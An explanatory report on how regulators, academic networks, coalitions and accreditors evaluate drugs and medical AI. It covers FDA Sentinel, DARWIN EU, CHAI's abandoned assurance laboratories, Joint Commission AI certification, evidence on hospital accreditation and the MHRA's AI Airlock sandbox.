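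The FDA advanced 86 studies through Sentinel from 2022 to 2024. The studies contributed to two advisory committee meetings, one product withdrawal, four label changes and five reviews of applications for approval. In 17 other cases, the FDA decided that it did not need to act, partly because of Sentinel data. If none of these outcomes overlap, they account for 29 studies, or about a third of the total. A decision not to act can be as useful as a new warning, but it is hard to tell whether the FDA would have acted without the study. These figures come from an assessment that Sentinel's operations centre wrote with the FDA, which funds the centre, so the assessment is not independent.

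Sentinel's longer record includes 784 analyses since 2016 and 12 label changes. One study can include several analyses, and many analyses were never meant to change a label, so 1.5% is not the share of Sentinel's work that affected one. Some analyses measured shortages, for example. When a manufacturer stopped distributing injectable methotrexate in 2023, the FDA used Sentinel to check whether children with cancer were still getting it, and found little change.

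Sentinel is less useful for medical software because insurance claims often omit the device model. In December 2026, ECRI, a health care safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026).

### DARWIN EU

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) set up a similar network, DARWIN EU, in 2022. Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam coordinates it. By February 2026 the network had 40 data partners in 18 European countries, with records on more than 250 million patients, according to the EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making*.

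One of the agency's committees, an HTA body or another public body usually proposes the research question. Patient organisations can also take part. For example, Cystic Fibrosis Europe worked with the EMA on two studies of how cystic fibrosis is treated, which gives patients a say in what regulators investigate as well as in how they judge the answer. Staff first check whether the partners' records include the disease, drug and outcomes in question, and about three quarters of proposed topics pass. The researchers then write a protocol, and each hospital or other data partner seeks any local approval it needs before running the analysis. Local review takes a median of 23 days, though eight partners now have standing approval for such studies.

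In the year to 7 February 2026, the EMA completed 43 studies and had another 45 under way, a total of 88, up from 59 a year earlier. Of the 88, 73 used DARWIN EU and 15 used separate research contracts. The median DARWIN EU study took 4.8 months from protocol approval to results, compared with EMA's figure of four months in the previous report. The studies had become more complex, but even the simplest kind took 4.6 months, and regulators sometimes need an answer within weeks. The full wait is longer, because these times exclude the period before the protocol is approved.

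The EMA reports that 30% of studies directly supported a formal regulatory decision. This figure comes from a survey of the people who had requested 40 completed studies. Of these, 27 replied, so the figure represents about eight studies. The true share would be 20% if none of the other 13 studies informed a decision, and just over half if all of them did. Like the FDA, the EMA counts a decision to change nothing as a regulatory decision. Another 44% of respondents said the results had improved their clinical or methodological knowledge, which is useful but closer to process evidence.

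Respondents most often complained that results differed between countries in ways that were hard to interpret. Some of these differences come from how doctors record diseases, and better data standards could reduce them. Others reflect real differences between patients and health systems. People working on cystic fibrosis also found that ordinary records lacked details that specialist registries hold.

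One test compared results from DARWIN EU with those of randomised trials. Researchers matched people with advanced lung cancer who had received immunotherapy to similar people who had received chemotherapy. Patients who received pembrolizumab, the most common immunotherapy, lived longer, as they had in the trials. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the trial results beforehand, and the method may work less well for a drug whose users differ from other patients in ways the records do not show.

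### Two networks study clozapine

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic used these networks to reconsider clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatments. Clozapine can cause a dangerous loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. Patients therefore needed regular blood tests, and the burden probably kept some people from taking a drug that could have helped them.

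The DARWIN EU study covered more than 40,000 new users in five databases. Severe loss of white cells was very rare, and most cases occurred in the first two months. The EMA's drug safety committee used the results, with other evidence, to recommend less frequent tests.

In the United States, pharmacists and doctors had to document test results under a safety programme. The FDA began to review this programme in September 2023, and used Sentinel to study how often patients had the tests and how often their white cell counts fell. In November 2024, its advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary. The FDA announced the end of the programme in February 2025, and the programme closed that June. The FDA still advises doctors to test patients' blood.

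This is good decision evidence, although neither regulator relied on a single study and the FDA had already stopped enforcing parts of its programme. The FDA expects the change to make clozapine easier to get. The two networks could now provide outcome evidence by counting how many more people start the drug and how many develop serious infections.

### Regulatory science centres

Regulatory science is research on how to test and judge products, such as finding a blood measurement that predicts whether a drug works. The FDA funds universities to do it through its Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation, or CERSIs. The agency publishes its research priorities and invites universities to compete for grants. The winners carry out studies, hold workshops and train scientists, including FDA staff. They report their findings to the agency and usually publish them, and FDA scientists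 may then use them in guidance or product reviews. The FDA's *Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation (CERSIs)* describes the program as a collaboration between academia, industry and the agency.

Georgetown and the University of Maryland won FDA grants for regulatory science centres in 2011, partly because they were close to the agency's staff, according to Pink Sheet's *Good Neighbors Make Good Regulatory Science Centers, FDA Decides* (2011). Later centres included Johns Hopkins and partnerships between Yale and the Mayo Clinic and between Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco. The Johns Hopkins project runs from September 2016 to August 2028, and one 2024 supplement to its grant was worth $259,411, according to NIH RePORTER's *Johns Hopkins Center of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation*.

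The UK has given its centres less time. Seventeen networks received initial funding to explore ideas, according to UKRI's *Developing regulatory science to advance healthcare*, and seven centres began work in 2025. The MHRA and its partners invested £6.2 million in the seven centres, up to £1 million each, according to the MHRA's *Centres of Excellence for Regulatory Science and Innovation (CERSIs)*. The University of Strathclyde's *New centre of excellence to drive digital innovation in medicines regulation* describes its centre as a 12-month project, while the University of Liverpool's *Centre of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation in Pharmacogenomics* gives a period of about 20 months. A year may be enough to draft a framework or train some companies, but it leaves little time to test the framework in hospitals and see whether the regulator uses it.

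Two of the seven centres, CERSI-AI and RADIANT-CERSI, work on AI and digital health. Alastair Denniston, who heads CERSI-AI at the University of Birmingham, also chaired the UK's commission on AI regulation, so the centre's expertise could reach the government directly. The MHRA's *AI Airlock, CERSIs and a new global AI network for health regulators* (2025) reports that RADIANT-CERSI has offered companies an Innovator Support Programme, and describes the centres as supporting the MHRA's work alongside its sandbox for medical AI. Helping companies can teach researchers where the rules are unclear. But a centre that advises both a regulator and the companies it regulates needs to keep the two roles separate, or its research may start to favour its clients.

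It is too early to know whether the UK centres have changed how the MHRA treats products. Even for older programmes, the usual measures are little help in judging this. *Application of implementation science framework to develop and adopt regulatory science* reports that the FDA tracked scientific training, the use of new science in its processes, and infrastructure for evaluating new technology. Other regulators had not formally documented any measures. A better test would be to have each centre name, before a project starts, the decision its results might change, and then to check two years later whether they changed it.

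### Agreeing on methods

Universities can also influence regulators by helping to write the methods that companies should follow. European law requires makers of high-risk devices to provide sufficient clinical evidence but leaves much room for argument about what is sufficient. From 2021 to 2024, the European Society of Cardiology and Europe's federation of orthopaedic societies led CORE-MD, an EU-funded project to propose clearer standards. Universities, regulators, patient representatives and some of the private bodies that certify devices in Europe took part.

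The researchers first reviewed published studies of high-risk heart and orthopaedic devices, many of which had no randomised comparison group. They then proposed methods for evaluating such devices, including a risk score for medical AI, which Frank Rademakers and colleagues describe in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device software* (2025). The score covers how well established the link is between the software's output and the patient's condition, how well the software performs technically, and what could happen to patients when doctors use it. Makers of high-scoring software should run extensive clinical studies before sale, while makers of low-scoring software could do less beforehand and collect more data afterwards.

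The score would help a regulator treat a program that measures a bone on an X-ray differently from one that recommends cancer treatment, but EU law does not require anyone to use it. National regulators agree on shared guidance through the Medical Device Coordination Group, and CORE-MD could only make recommendations to that group. In 2024 the group issued guidance on devices for rare conditions. Many of these conditions affect children, and CORE-MD had also studied children's devices. This overlap is weak evidence that CORE-MD influenced the guidance, because the shortage of such devices was already well known.

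The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), which the FDA and Duke University founded in 2007, has a clearer record of adoption. Its members include companies, universities, patient groups and government agencies. Its project teams study a problem in clinical trials, often through surveys or interviews, and then agree on recommendations.

An early CTTI survey found that many trial sponsors checked their data by sending staff to every hospital to compare it with patients' medical records, which is slow and expensive. The FDA drew on the survey in its 2013 guidance, which encouraged sponsors to focus on errors that could harm patients or distort the results. CTTI also recommended that trials at many hospitals use a single ethics board. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to require this for most of the multi-site studies it funded, and in 2020 the revised Common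 Rule extended the requirement to most other federally funded ones. CTTI's influence on this change is uncertain because the government had already proposed it in 2011.

The FDA's device centre has tried a looser arrangement called a collaborative community, a standing group in which companies, doctors, patients, academics and FDA staff work on a shared problem, such as how to measure the results of heart valve treatment. The FDA takes part but does not run the group. One community, on manufacturing quality, is linked to a voluntary programme in which outside appraisers assess how well a company makes its devices. The FDA set out its role in the programme in 2023 guidance, and it offers participants some regulatory flexibility, a real change in practice that companies had good reason to want.

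The device centre aimed to join at least ten new communities by the end of 2020. This target tracked only participation, so a group could meet for years without agreeing on a single measure and still count towards it.

### Who pays, and who profits

Most of this work depends on government funding. The Trump administration wanted to cut the FDA's public funding by 11.5% in 2026, according to *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget; Makary offers details on staff attrition* (Mezher, 2025). It proposed further cuts for 2027, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s FY 2027 Budget Proposes Non-User Fee Funding Cuts*. Congress sets the final amounts, so these proposals do not show that any university centre lost money. Some money was also moving to new priorities. In March 2026, the FDA invited applications for research on real-world data, AI and access to experimental treatments (FDA, 2026).

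Sentinel's funding has become less certain without a formal cut. Harvard Medical School reported an earlier contract of up to $220 million over five years, or $44 million a year. In March 2026 Harvard Pilgrim received a temporary contract worth up to $31.7 million over 18 months, or about $21 million a year, according to HigherGov (2026). Both figures are maximums, and the earlier contract also paid for a new innovation centre, so actual spending may not have halved. But the temporary contract initially ran for only six months, which makes it hard to keep skilled staff.

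The FDA also proposes that, under Sentinel 3.0, its own staff carry out analyses in place of contractors. The FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026) describes a single company that would obtain data from many sources and supply it through a government-owned platform, with a separate contract for scientific support. These changes might produce answers faster, but they would give outside academics less say in how studies are done, and those academics might be the people most likely to notice a flaw in the agency's reasoning. The FDA could preserve some of this check by continuing to publish Sentinel's methods and code so that other researchers can repeat the work.

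Drug companies pay for part of Sentinel through fees that they renegotiate with the FDA every five years. At a meeting on 10 December 2025, they asked for wider access to Sentinel's data and quarterly meetings about it, according to FDA minutes. They also argued that their fees should add to public funding, not replace it. That principle is reasonable, but negotiating the fees lets companies help decide the budget of a system that looks for problems with their products. The EMA lets companies comment on some study protocols that concern their own drugs. Their comments may correct mistakes, and publishing the protocols makes it easier for outsiders to spot changes that favour the company.

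Academics can have a financial interest too. Since 1980, US universities have been able to own patents on inventions made with federal money, and they share the royalties with the inventors. A professor who helps write a standard for AI tools may therefore profit if a particular tool meets it. The surgeons who helped DePuy design the ASR hip received royalties from the company. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people who understand the technology best.

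*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined votes by nearly 1,400 members of the FDA's drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it than members with no ties, but members who also had ties to its competitors were not. The study could not show that the money changed anyone's mind, since a company may hire experts who already like its drug. Still, the finding suggests that a methods group should worry more about a member with one patent or one sponsor than about a member who has advised several competing companies.

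Academics also have a career interest in publishing papers, whether or not a regulator uses them. Sentinel researchers published 51 papers from 2022 to 2024, compared with four label changes. But a paper can sometimes reach people whom a regulator cannot. An analysis of Sentinel data found that 9.4% of Covid patients who were not in hospital received steroids within two weeks of diagnosis, although guidelines advised against this in mild and moderate cases. The FDA does not control what doctors prescribe, but the researchers published the result in a medical journal, and it contributed to an official warning to doctors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

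## Coalitions and accreditors that set standards for medical AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of American hospitals, universities and technology companies, tried to organise the testing of medical AI products itself, whereas universities in Sentinel answer the FDA's questions. Brian Anderson, a physician, helped found CHAI in 2021 while working at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. He now leads the coalition, which by 2025 had about 3,000 member organisations, including hospitals, technology companies, professional societies and patient groups.

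### The plan for a national network of laboratories

CHAI's best-known idea was the assurance laboratory, an independent body that tests health care AI products against agreed standards. Nigam Shah, John Halamka, Suchi Saria and colleagues proposed a national network of them in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, which *JAMA* published online in December 2023. They argued that guidance for evaluating medical AI already existed, but that there was no public, nationwide way to apply it to particular products.

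They also considered local, commercial and government-run laboratories, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* notes that small hospitals lack the resources to run their own laboratories and that laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. A network based at big academic hospitals would not entirely avoid those problems. For example, Halamka's employer, the Mayo Clinic, developed AI tools and had a laboratory that tested other companies' products.

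CHAI relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024, with two federal officials as non-voting board members. Troy Tazbaz ran the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, and Micky Tripathi coordinated health IT policy at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said at the launch that AI oversight was "too large to be contained within the FDA". Anderson expected about 30 laboratories to open that year and planned to publish report cards on AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

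Republicans in Congress objected. At a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that some of CHAI's leaders worked for Mayo, which had more than 200 AI deployments, according to Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. In June, Republican lawmakers told the FDA that CHAI did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance.

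Tazbaz and Tripathi left the board within three weeks of that letter. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that a new role overseeing AI across HHS could create conflicts of interest, and the FDA said it no longer needed to engage with CHAI at that level. Both reasons are plausible, though the timing suggests that the criticism also mattered.

HHS continued to promote the laboratories without them. In September 2024 its deputy secretary announced that the government would launch a national network, and Anderson said then that he did not know what this meant. Days before President Biden left office, HHS published a strategic plan that raised the possibility of new rules to support private testing.

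In October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss basic questions that were still unsettled: who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Anderson was meanwhile telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

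CHAI's plan for assurance labs collapsed in early 2025. Anderson says one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and could not afford to do the same for many more. After this and similar conversations, CHAI decided to help hospitals manage the AI they already had. It did not announce the change until June, when Anderson was still telling members that "the assurance labs are not dead". He now calls the idea a misstep.

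### How a laboratory would have tested a product

CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* says the laboratories would measure a product's accuracy overall and in different groups of patients, simulate its use in a hospital's workflow, and study whether clinicians found it usable. Monitoring would continue after hospitals installed the product. CHAI planned to certify laboratories against ISO 17025, an international standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, and to make the results public.

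The closest thing to a working laboratory was a service run by the software company BeeKeeperAI with two medical schools, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. CHAI certified it in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes how the service would test software for chronic heart failure. The developer first lists the kinds of data its model needs. The schools select that data from a large set of patient records they have already prepared. The model then runs on the selected data inside BeeKeeperAI's platform, which protects both the patients' data and the developer's design. A simple test takes a week or two.

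A hospital could not learn from the service how the software would perform on its own patients. Suppose a tool detects 90% of people with heart failure and correctly clears 90% of people without it. If 200 of 1,000 patients in the test records have heart failure, the tool raises 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alerts are right. In a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 patients have heart failure, it raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about 16% of its alerts are right. Doctors at the clinic would soon learn to ignore the tool, even though it is equally accurate in both places.

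The detection rate may also differ between hospitals. A central test can still rule out products that perform badly everywhere, which would save each hospital from having to find the same fault itself.

### Who pays, and who is the customer

Under BeeKeeperAI's scheme, developers paid a price that depended on the data, the model's complexity and the time required. When the service opened, it was not testing any models and had none lined up. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, explained that many start-ups were not ready, while others were already selling a product and feared that another test might cause trouble.

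CHAI had also dropped compulsory publication, so developers could decide whether and when to publish their results. This would have made the published results too favourable. If a tool really detects 85% of cases and three laboratories each test it on 100 patients with the disease, chance alone would make their results differ by several points, and the best result would average about 88%. A developer that published only the best result would overstate its product's accuracy even if no laboratory made a mistake.

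CHAI's intended customers included developers, hospitals and insurers. A developer wants a test result that helps it sell, while a hospital wants to know about weaknesses before it signs a contract. A laboratory that depends on developers' fees has some reason to please them, although accreditation and a public record of every test would limit this incentive.

Ownership also complicated testing, because hospitals control the patient records, developers own the models, and an academic hospital that tests a company's model may be building a rival. BeeKeeperAI's platform could keep the model's design secret from the hospital, but other conflicts remained. Mount Sinai, for example, had invested in BeeKeeperAI and stood to gain if the testing business grew. CHAI required certified services to disclose such interests.

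### The government turns against CHAI

On 1 October 2025, Politico reported that Trump administration officials opposed what it called a "quasi-regulatory" effort by technology companies and hospitals, as summarised in KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups*. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, said he wanted to correct the impression that the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) was a regulator or "a super pseudo regulator", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

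In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, O'Neill and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused the Biden administration of outsourcing a regulator's duties to the companies that stood to profit. They said HHS would not make taxpayers fund laboratories that it could not hold accountable, but they welcomed groups that offered advice on best practice. On 8 October the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wrote that CHAI must not build a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. Anderson replied in a letter to members that CHAI had no regulatory role.

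Amazon and Microsoft, two of CHAI's founding companies, then left. By 10 October Amazon had not renewed its membership and Microsoft was reviewing its own. Neither linked this to the administration, according to a newsletter from the health news site STAT, *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025). Microsoft later left, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, stepped down from CHAI's board. The attack probably had some influence, since both companies do a great deal of business with the government, but Amazon may have decided earlier. Anderson said that CHAI lost no hospitals or other care providers.

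### Two explanations of the failure

Critics thought large companies and hospitals were trying to control who could enter the market. O'Neill worried that start-ups would feel obliged to join CHAI and submit their products to their competitors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in such start-ups, made a similar complaint.

Some of the critics' claims were wrong. HHS had never given CHAI regulatory power, and CHAI could not stop a company from selling a product. Michael Pencina, a CHAI founder, said that large technology companies had only one of the seven votes on its board. Anderson told Gizmodo that about 700 members were start-ups. But Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* also reports that founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that helped shape CHAI's governance.

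The fear of an unaccountable regulator was more reasonable as a prediction. If most hospitals had refused to buy untested products, or HHS had adopted rules that favoured the laboratories, a voluntary test would have become hard to avoid, and a start-up that thought it unfair would have needed somewhere to appeal. Federal officials on the board might have provided some public accountability, but they had no votes, and their presence made CHAI look more official than it was. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that to guard against capture, outsiders must be able to challenge and replace the third party. That would have required several competing laboratories and open access to their methods.

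Anderson says CHAI misjudged demand. It had expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing before purchase, but they turned out to care more about monitoring afterwards. The timing supports his explanation. When the plan collapsed, months before the attack in October 2025, CHAI was meeting officials of the new administration and thought relations were good. Politics may still have contributed. Congressional criticism had begun in 2024, and after that year's election four Republicans wrote to HHS to oppose laboratories made up of competing companies, again warning of regulatory capture.

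The tests may also have been valuable despite low demand. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and would save each of 200 hospitals $5,000 by helping them avoid a bad product. Together they would save $1 million, but no single hospital would buy the test, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. The developer might pay if a good result won it more customers, but hospitals were buying untested products anyway. At a congressional hearing in September 2025, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, asked why anyone would adopt best practices "if there's no incentive to use them", according to notes by AMCP (2025), a pharmacy organisation.

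Both explanations leave out how CHAI managed the project. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that it had promised specific products before its members agreed on priorities. In February 2026, CHAI asked the companies that had replaced the laboratories to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

### Guidance, playbooks and a certificate

CHAI's new approach relied on the Joint Commission, the largest US health care accreditor, which evaluates more than 23,000 organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal standards, so most hospitals already know its inspectors well. The two organisations announced a partnership in June 2025, while CHAI's laboratory plan was fading.

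The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on 17 September 2025. It recommends that hospitals adopt AI policies, test tools locally and monitor them in use, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding and notes that it also covers privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events. According to the guidance, FDA review is not enough because even an approved tool can cause errors if it disrupts the way a hospital works (Joint Commission, 2025).

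In May 2026, CHAI turned this into a set of playbooks, with practical instructions on setting up an oversight committee, assessing risks, managing suppliers and looking after a tool from purchase to retirement. The Joint Commission used them to build a voluntary certification, which it launched in early June. Organisations do not need to hold its ordinary accreditation to apply. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas:

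- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and checking safety and performance
- openness with patients, and staff education and training

The certification covers organisations, not products. It also does not assess whether a hospital has chosen appropriate uses for AI, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). A certified hospital might therefore use a stroke tool that misses many strokes, but the certificate should mean that the hospital has a process for noticing this and someone responsible for acting on it.

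Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission tried to avoid being too prescriptive so that small hospitals could adapt the standards. This should make it easier for a hospital without a data science team to take part. But two certified hospitals may do very different amounts of checking, and a patient or insurer cannot tell which one does more.

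### The first certified health system

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, announced on 29 July 2026 that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its digital chief, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor used a "tracer", a method from ordinary hospital inspections that follows one case through the whole organisation. In this review, the case was an AI tool from the health system's inventory. The assessor asked for the tool's contract, the data staff had used to evaluate it, their rating of its risks and the steps they had taken to introduce it.

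The assessor then asked staff whether they knew the tool was there and, if so, whether they followed its advice automatically or ignored it. An emergency nurse said she treated its output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count. These interviews are probably the most useful part of the review, because a written policy cannot show how people behave on a busy ward.

Certification took three weeks, according to Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (2026). Hackensack Meridian had already used its own governance framework for four years, so the certificate mostly recognised existing work. Certification may change more at hospitals that have no such framework. There are probably many of them, as Healthcare Dive cites surveys in which more than 80% of physicians used AI professionally but only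 27% of clinicians knew how their organisation was handling AI governance.

Tracing one tool reveals little about the others. Suppose a hospital has 50 AI tools and manages five of them badly. An assessor who picks a tool at random has a 10% chance of choosing a badly managed one. Picking three tools raises the chance of finding at least one to 28%, and the assessor would need to trace 18 to have a 90% chance. A good assessor would improve these odds by choosing the riskiest tools, but the number of tools is growing. The chief operating officer of Signal1, one of CHAI's partner companies, said health systems were moving from 50 tools to 100 and then 300.

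### Other accreditors and a laboratory for heart disease

URAC, an accreditor that works with insurers, pharmacies and other health companies, has standards both for organisations that develop AI and for those that use it. In August 2026 it gave its first AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). None of the three is a hospital. Accrediting developers is useful because many faults start with them, but URAC, like the Joint Commission, mainly judges how an organisation manages AI. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad 2026) gives a favourable account of going through accreditation. It is evidence about the process, and Gaikwad has a reason to value the result.

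The American Heart Association's approach is closer to CHAI's original idea. Its AI Assessment Lab, a partnership with the data company Dandelion Health, is designed to test software that predicts heart disease and related conditions. The lab judges products, so it could find that one tool misses more cases than another. Its narrow scope makes testing easier because one set of heart records can serve many tests and cardiologists already agree on how to measure many of the outcomes. But the lab can't help a hospital choose a tool to detect lung cancer, and the Heart Association still has to answer the questions about fees and publication that troubled CHAI.

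In December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for radiology departments that use AI, with ten pilot sites planned for 2027, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The college already runs the Assess-AI registry, so it could in principle check a department's results as well as its policies.

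Healthcare Dive's *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (2026) reports that Anderson still thinks the main obstacle is a lack of proof that AI tools work, and now hopes state regulatory sandboxes will help provide it.

### Does accreditation improve care?

The certificates are too new for anyone to know whether they help patients, but hospital accreditation is decades old. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals, 2,847 of them accredited by the Joint Commission, with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected instead. They used Medicare records of more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common types of surgery, and adjusted for differences between the patients and hospitals.

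| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for medical conditions than state-inspected hospitals. Their death rate for those conditions was also 0.4 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.8), but this difference did not meet the strict significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. If the difference were real and accreditation caused it, there would be one fewer death per 250 patients, a worthwhile benefit. However, patients rated state-inspected hospitals higher, and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission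 did no better on deaths or readmissions than those with other accreditors.

The study compares private inspectors with government ones. It can't show whether inspection itself works, because hospitals in both groups were inspected and had to meet Medicare's standards. The state-inspected hospitals were also more often small and rural, and adjustment may not have removed all the effects of these differences.

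In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during Joint Commission inspections with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. Because the inspections are unannounced, the two groups should be much alike. At 1,984 hospitals, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death per 800 admissions, and was barely statistically significant. Staff seem to take more care during inspections, and some of that extra care seems to fade afterwards.

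*The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon and colleagues, 2003) reports a rare randomised trial of accreditation, in which half of 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, entered an accreditation programme. Average compliance with the accreditor's standards rose from 38% to 76% in those hospitals and from 37% to 38% in the others. But of the separate measures of quality, only nurses' opinions of care clearly improved. The trial was small and fairly short, so it could have missed a modest benefit to patients. It still shows that a hospital can comply much more closely with a standard without a visible change in its care.

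Reviews of the wider research reach mixed conclusions. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren et al., 2016) found only two studies rigorous enough to include, including the South African trial. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein et al., 2021) used looser criteria and included 76 studies. It found fairly consistent improvements in safety culture, efficiency and adherence to recommended procedures, but no clear link between accreditation and patient satisfaction or readmissions. Results for deaths and infections conflicted. Most of the studies were not randomised, and hospitals that seek accreditation may already be improving.

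Accreditors also rarely withdraw accreditation, their strongest penalty. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that about 350 hospitals kept their Joint Commission accreditation in 2014 while violating Medicare's requirements. An accreditor depends on fees from the hospitals it judges, and cutting off a hospital's Medicare money could harm its patients. The AI certificate is voluntary, so withdrawing it would do less damage, but a hospital that expected to fail could choose not to apply.

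This record suggests that AI certification will probably lead more hospitals to keep lists of their tools, train staff and set up committees. It is much less certain that patients will benefit. Accreditation might work better for AI than for hospital care in general, because AI is easier to measure. An accreditor could ask how many brain haemorrhages a tool missed last year, whether misses rose after the last update and how long the hospital took to respond. It could then identify a poor tool even at a hospital with an excellent committee.

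Mammography offers a precedent for accrediting medical AI. The American College of Radiology began accrediting breast imaging departments in the 1980s, and its reviewers examined patients' mammograms and test images as well as equipment and qualifications. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 made accreditation compulsory and required the FDA to approve accreditors. Government auditors concluded in 1997 that image quality had improved, though they could not isolate the effect on patients' health. An equivalent programme for AI would send each department a set of scans with known diagnoses and check how well its software and radiologists read them together. The college could try this at its ten pilot sites in 2027.

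## Regulatory sandboxes and public commissions

Accreditors check products and hospitals against a standard, but for much medical AI nobody has settled what the standard should be. Regulators have tried to work this out through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes where they and developers test products to learn how the rules should apply. The MHRA has run one for AI devices, the AI Airlock, since 2024. It also set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which asked the public and professionals what the rules should achieve. Some US states go further and relax their rules while patients use the product.

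### How the AI Airlock works

Companies had to compete for a place in the AI Airlock pilot, which drew about 40 applications in two weeks in autumn 2024, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). Two members of staff read each application, looking for a product that was innovative, could benefit patients, raised a problem under the current rules and was ready to test. They shortlisted nine companies and chose five. One of the five became insolvent, and the other four finished the pilot.

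Phase 2 of the AI Airlock sandbox had 51 applicants, three quarters of them small or very small businesses, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Seven products took part, and there is a case study of each. The MHRA chose them to study three problems: how to keep a product within its stated purpose, how to manage and monitor software updates, and how to measure the accuracy of AI that analyses laboratory samples. This was a sensible way to choose, but it means the seven are not a typical sample of medical AI.

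Next, MHRA staff and outside experts list the laws, standards and guidance that apply to the product, and look for gaps and for passages that are ambiguous or out of date. In the pilot they studied five to ten documents for each problem. They found, for example, that UK rules did not explain whether a company could use artificial patient data as evidence that its device complied. The MHRA and the company then write a test plan together.

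Testing can take place in three settings. In a simulation, regulators, doctors, developers and others hold a workshop to discuss how the rules would apply to imagined situations. Virtual testing is done on a computer with real or artificial data. In the pilot, the company AutoMedica asked its software 436 medical questions. A version that looked up its answers in NICE's guidelines produced no made-up information, while an ordinary model produced some 23 times. In real-world testing, the software runs in its normal setting, but nobody uses its results to treat patients. Another pilot company, Newton's Tree, monitored AI at two hospitals in this way and found that doctors at one were relying on it too heavily.

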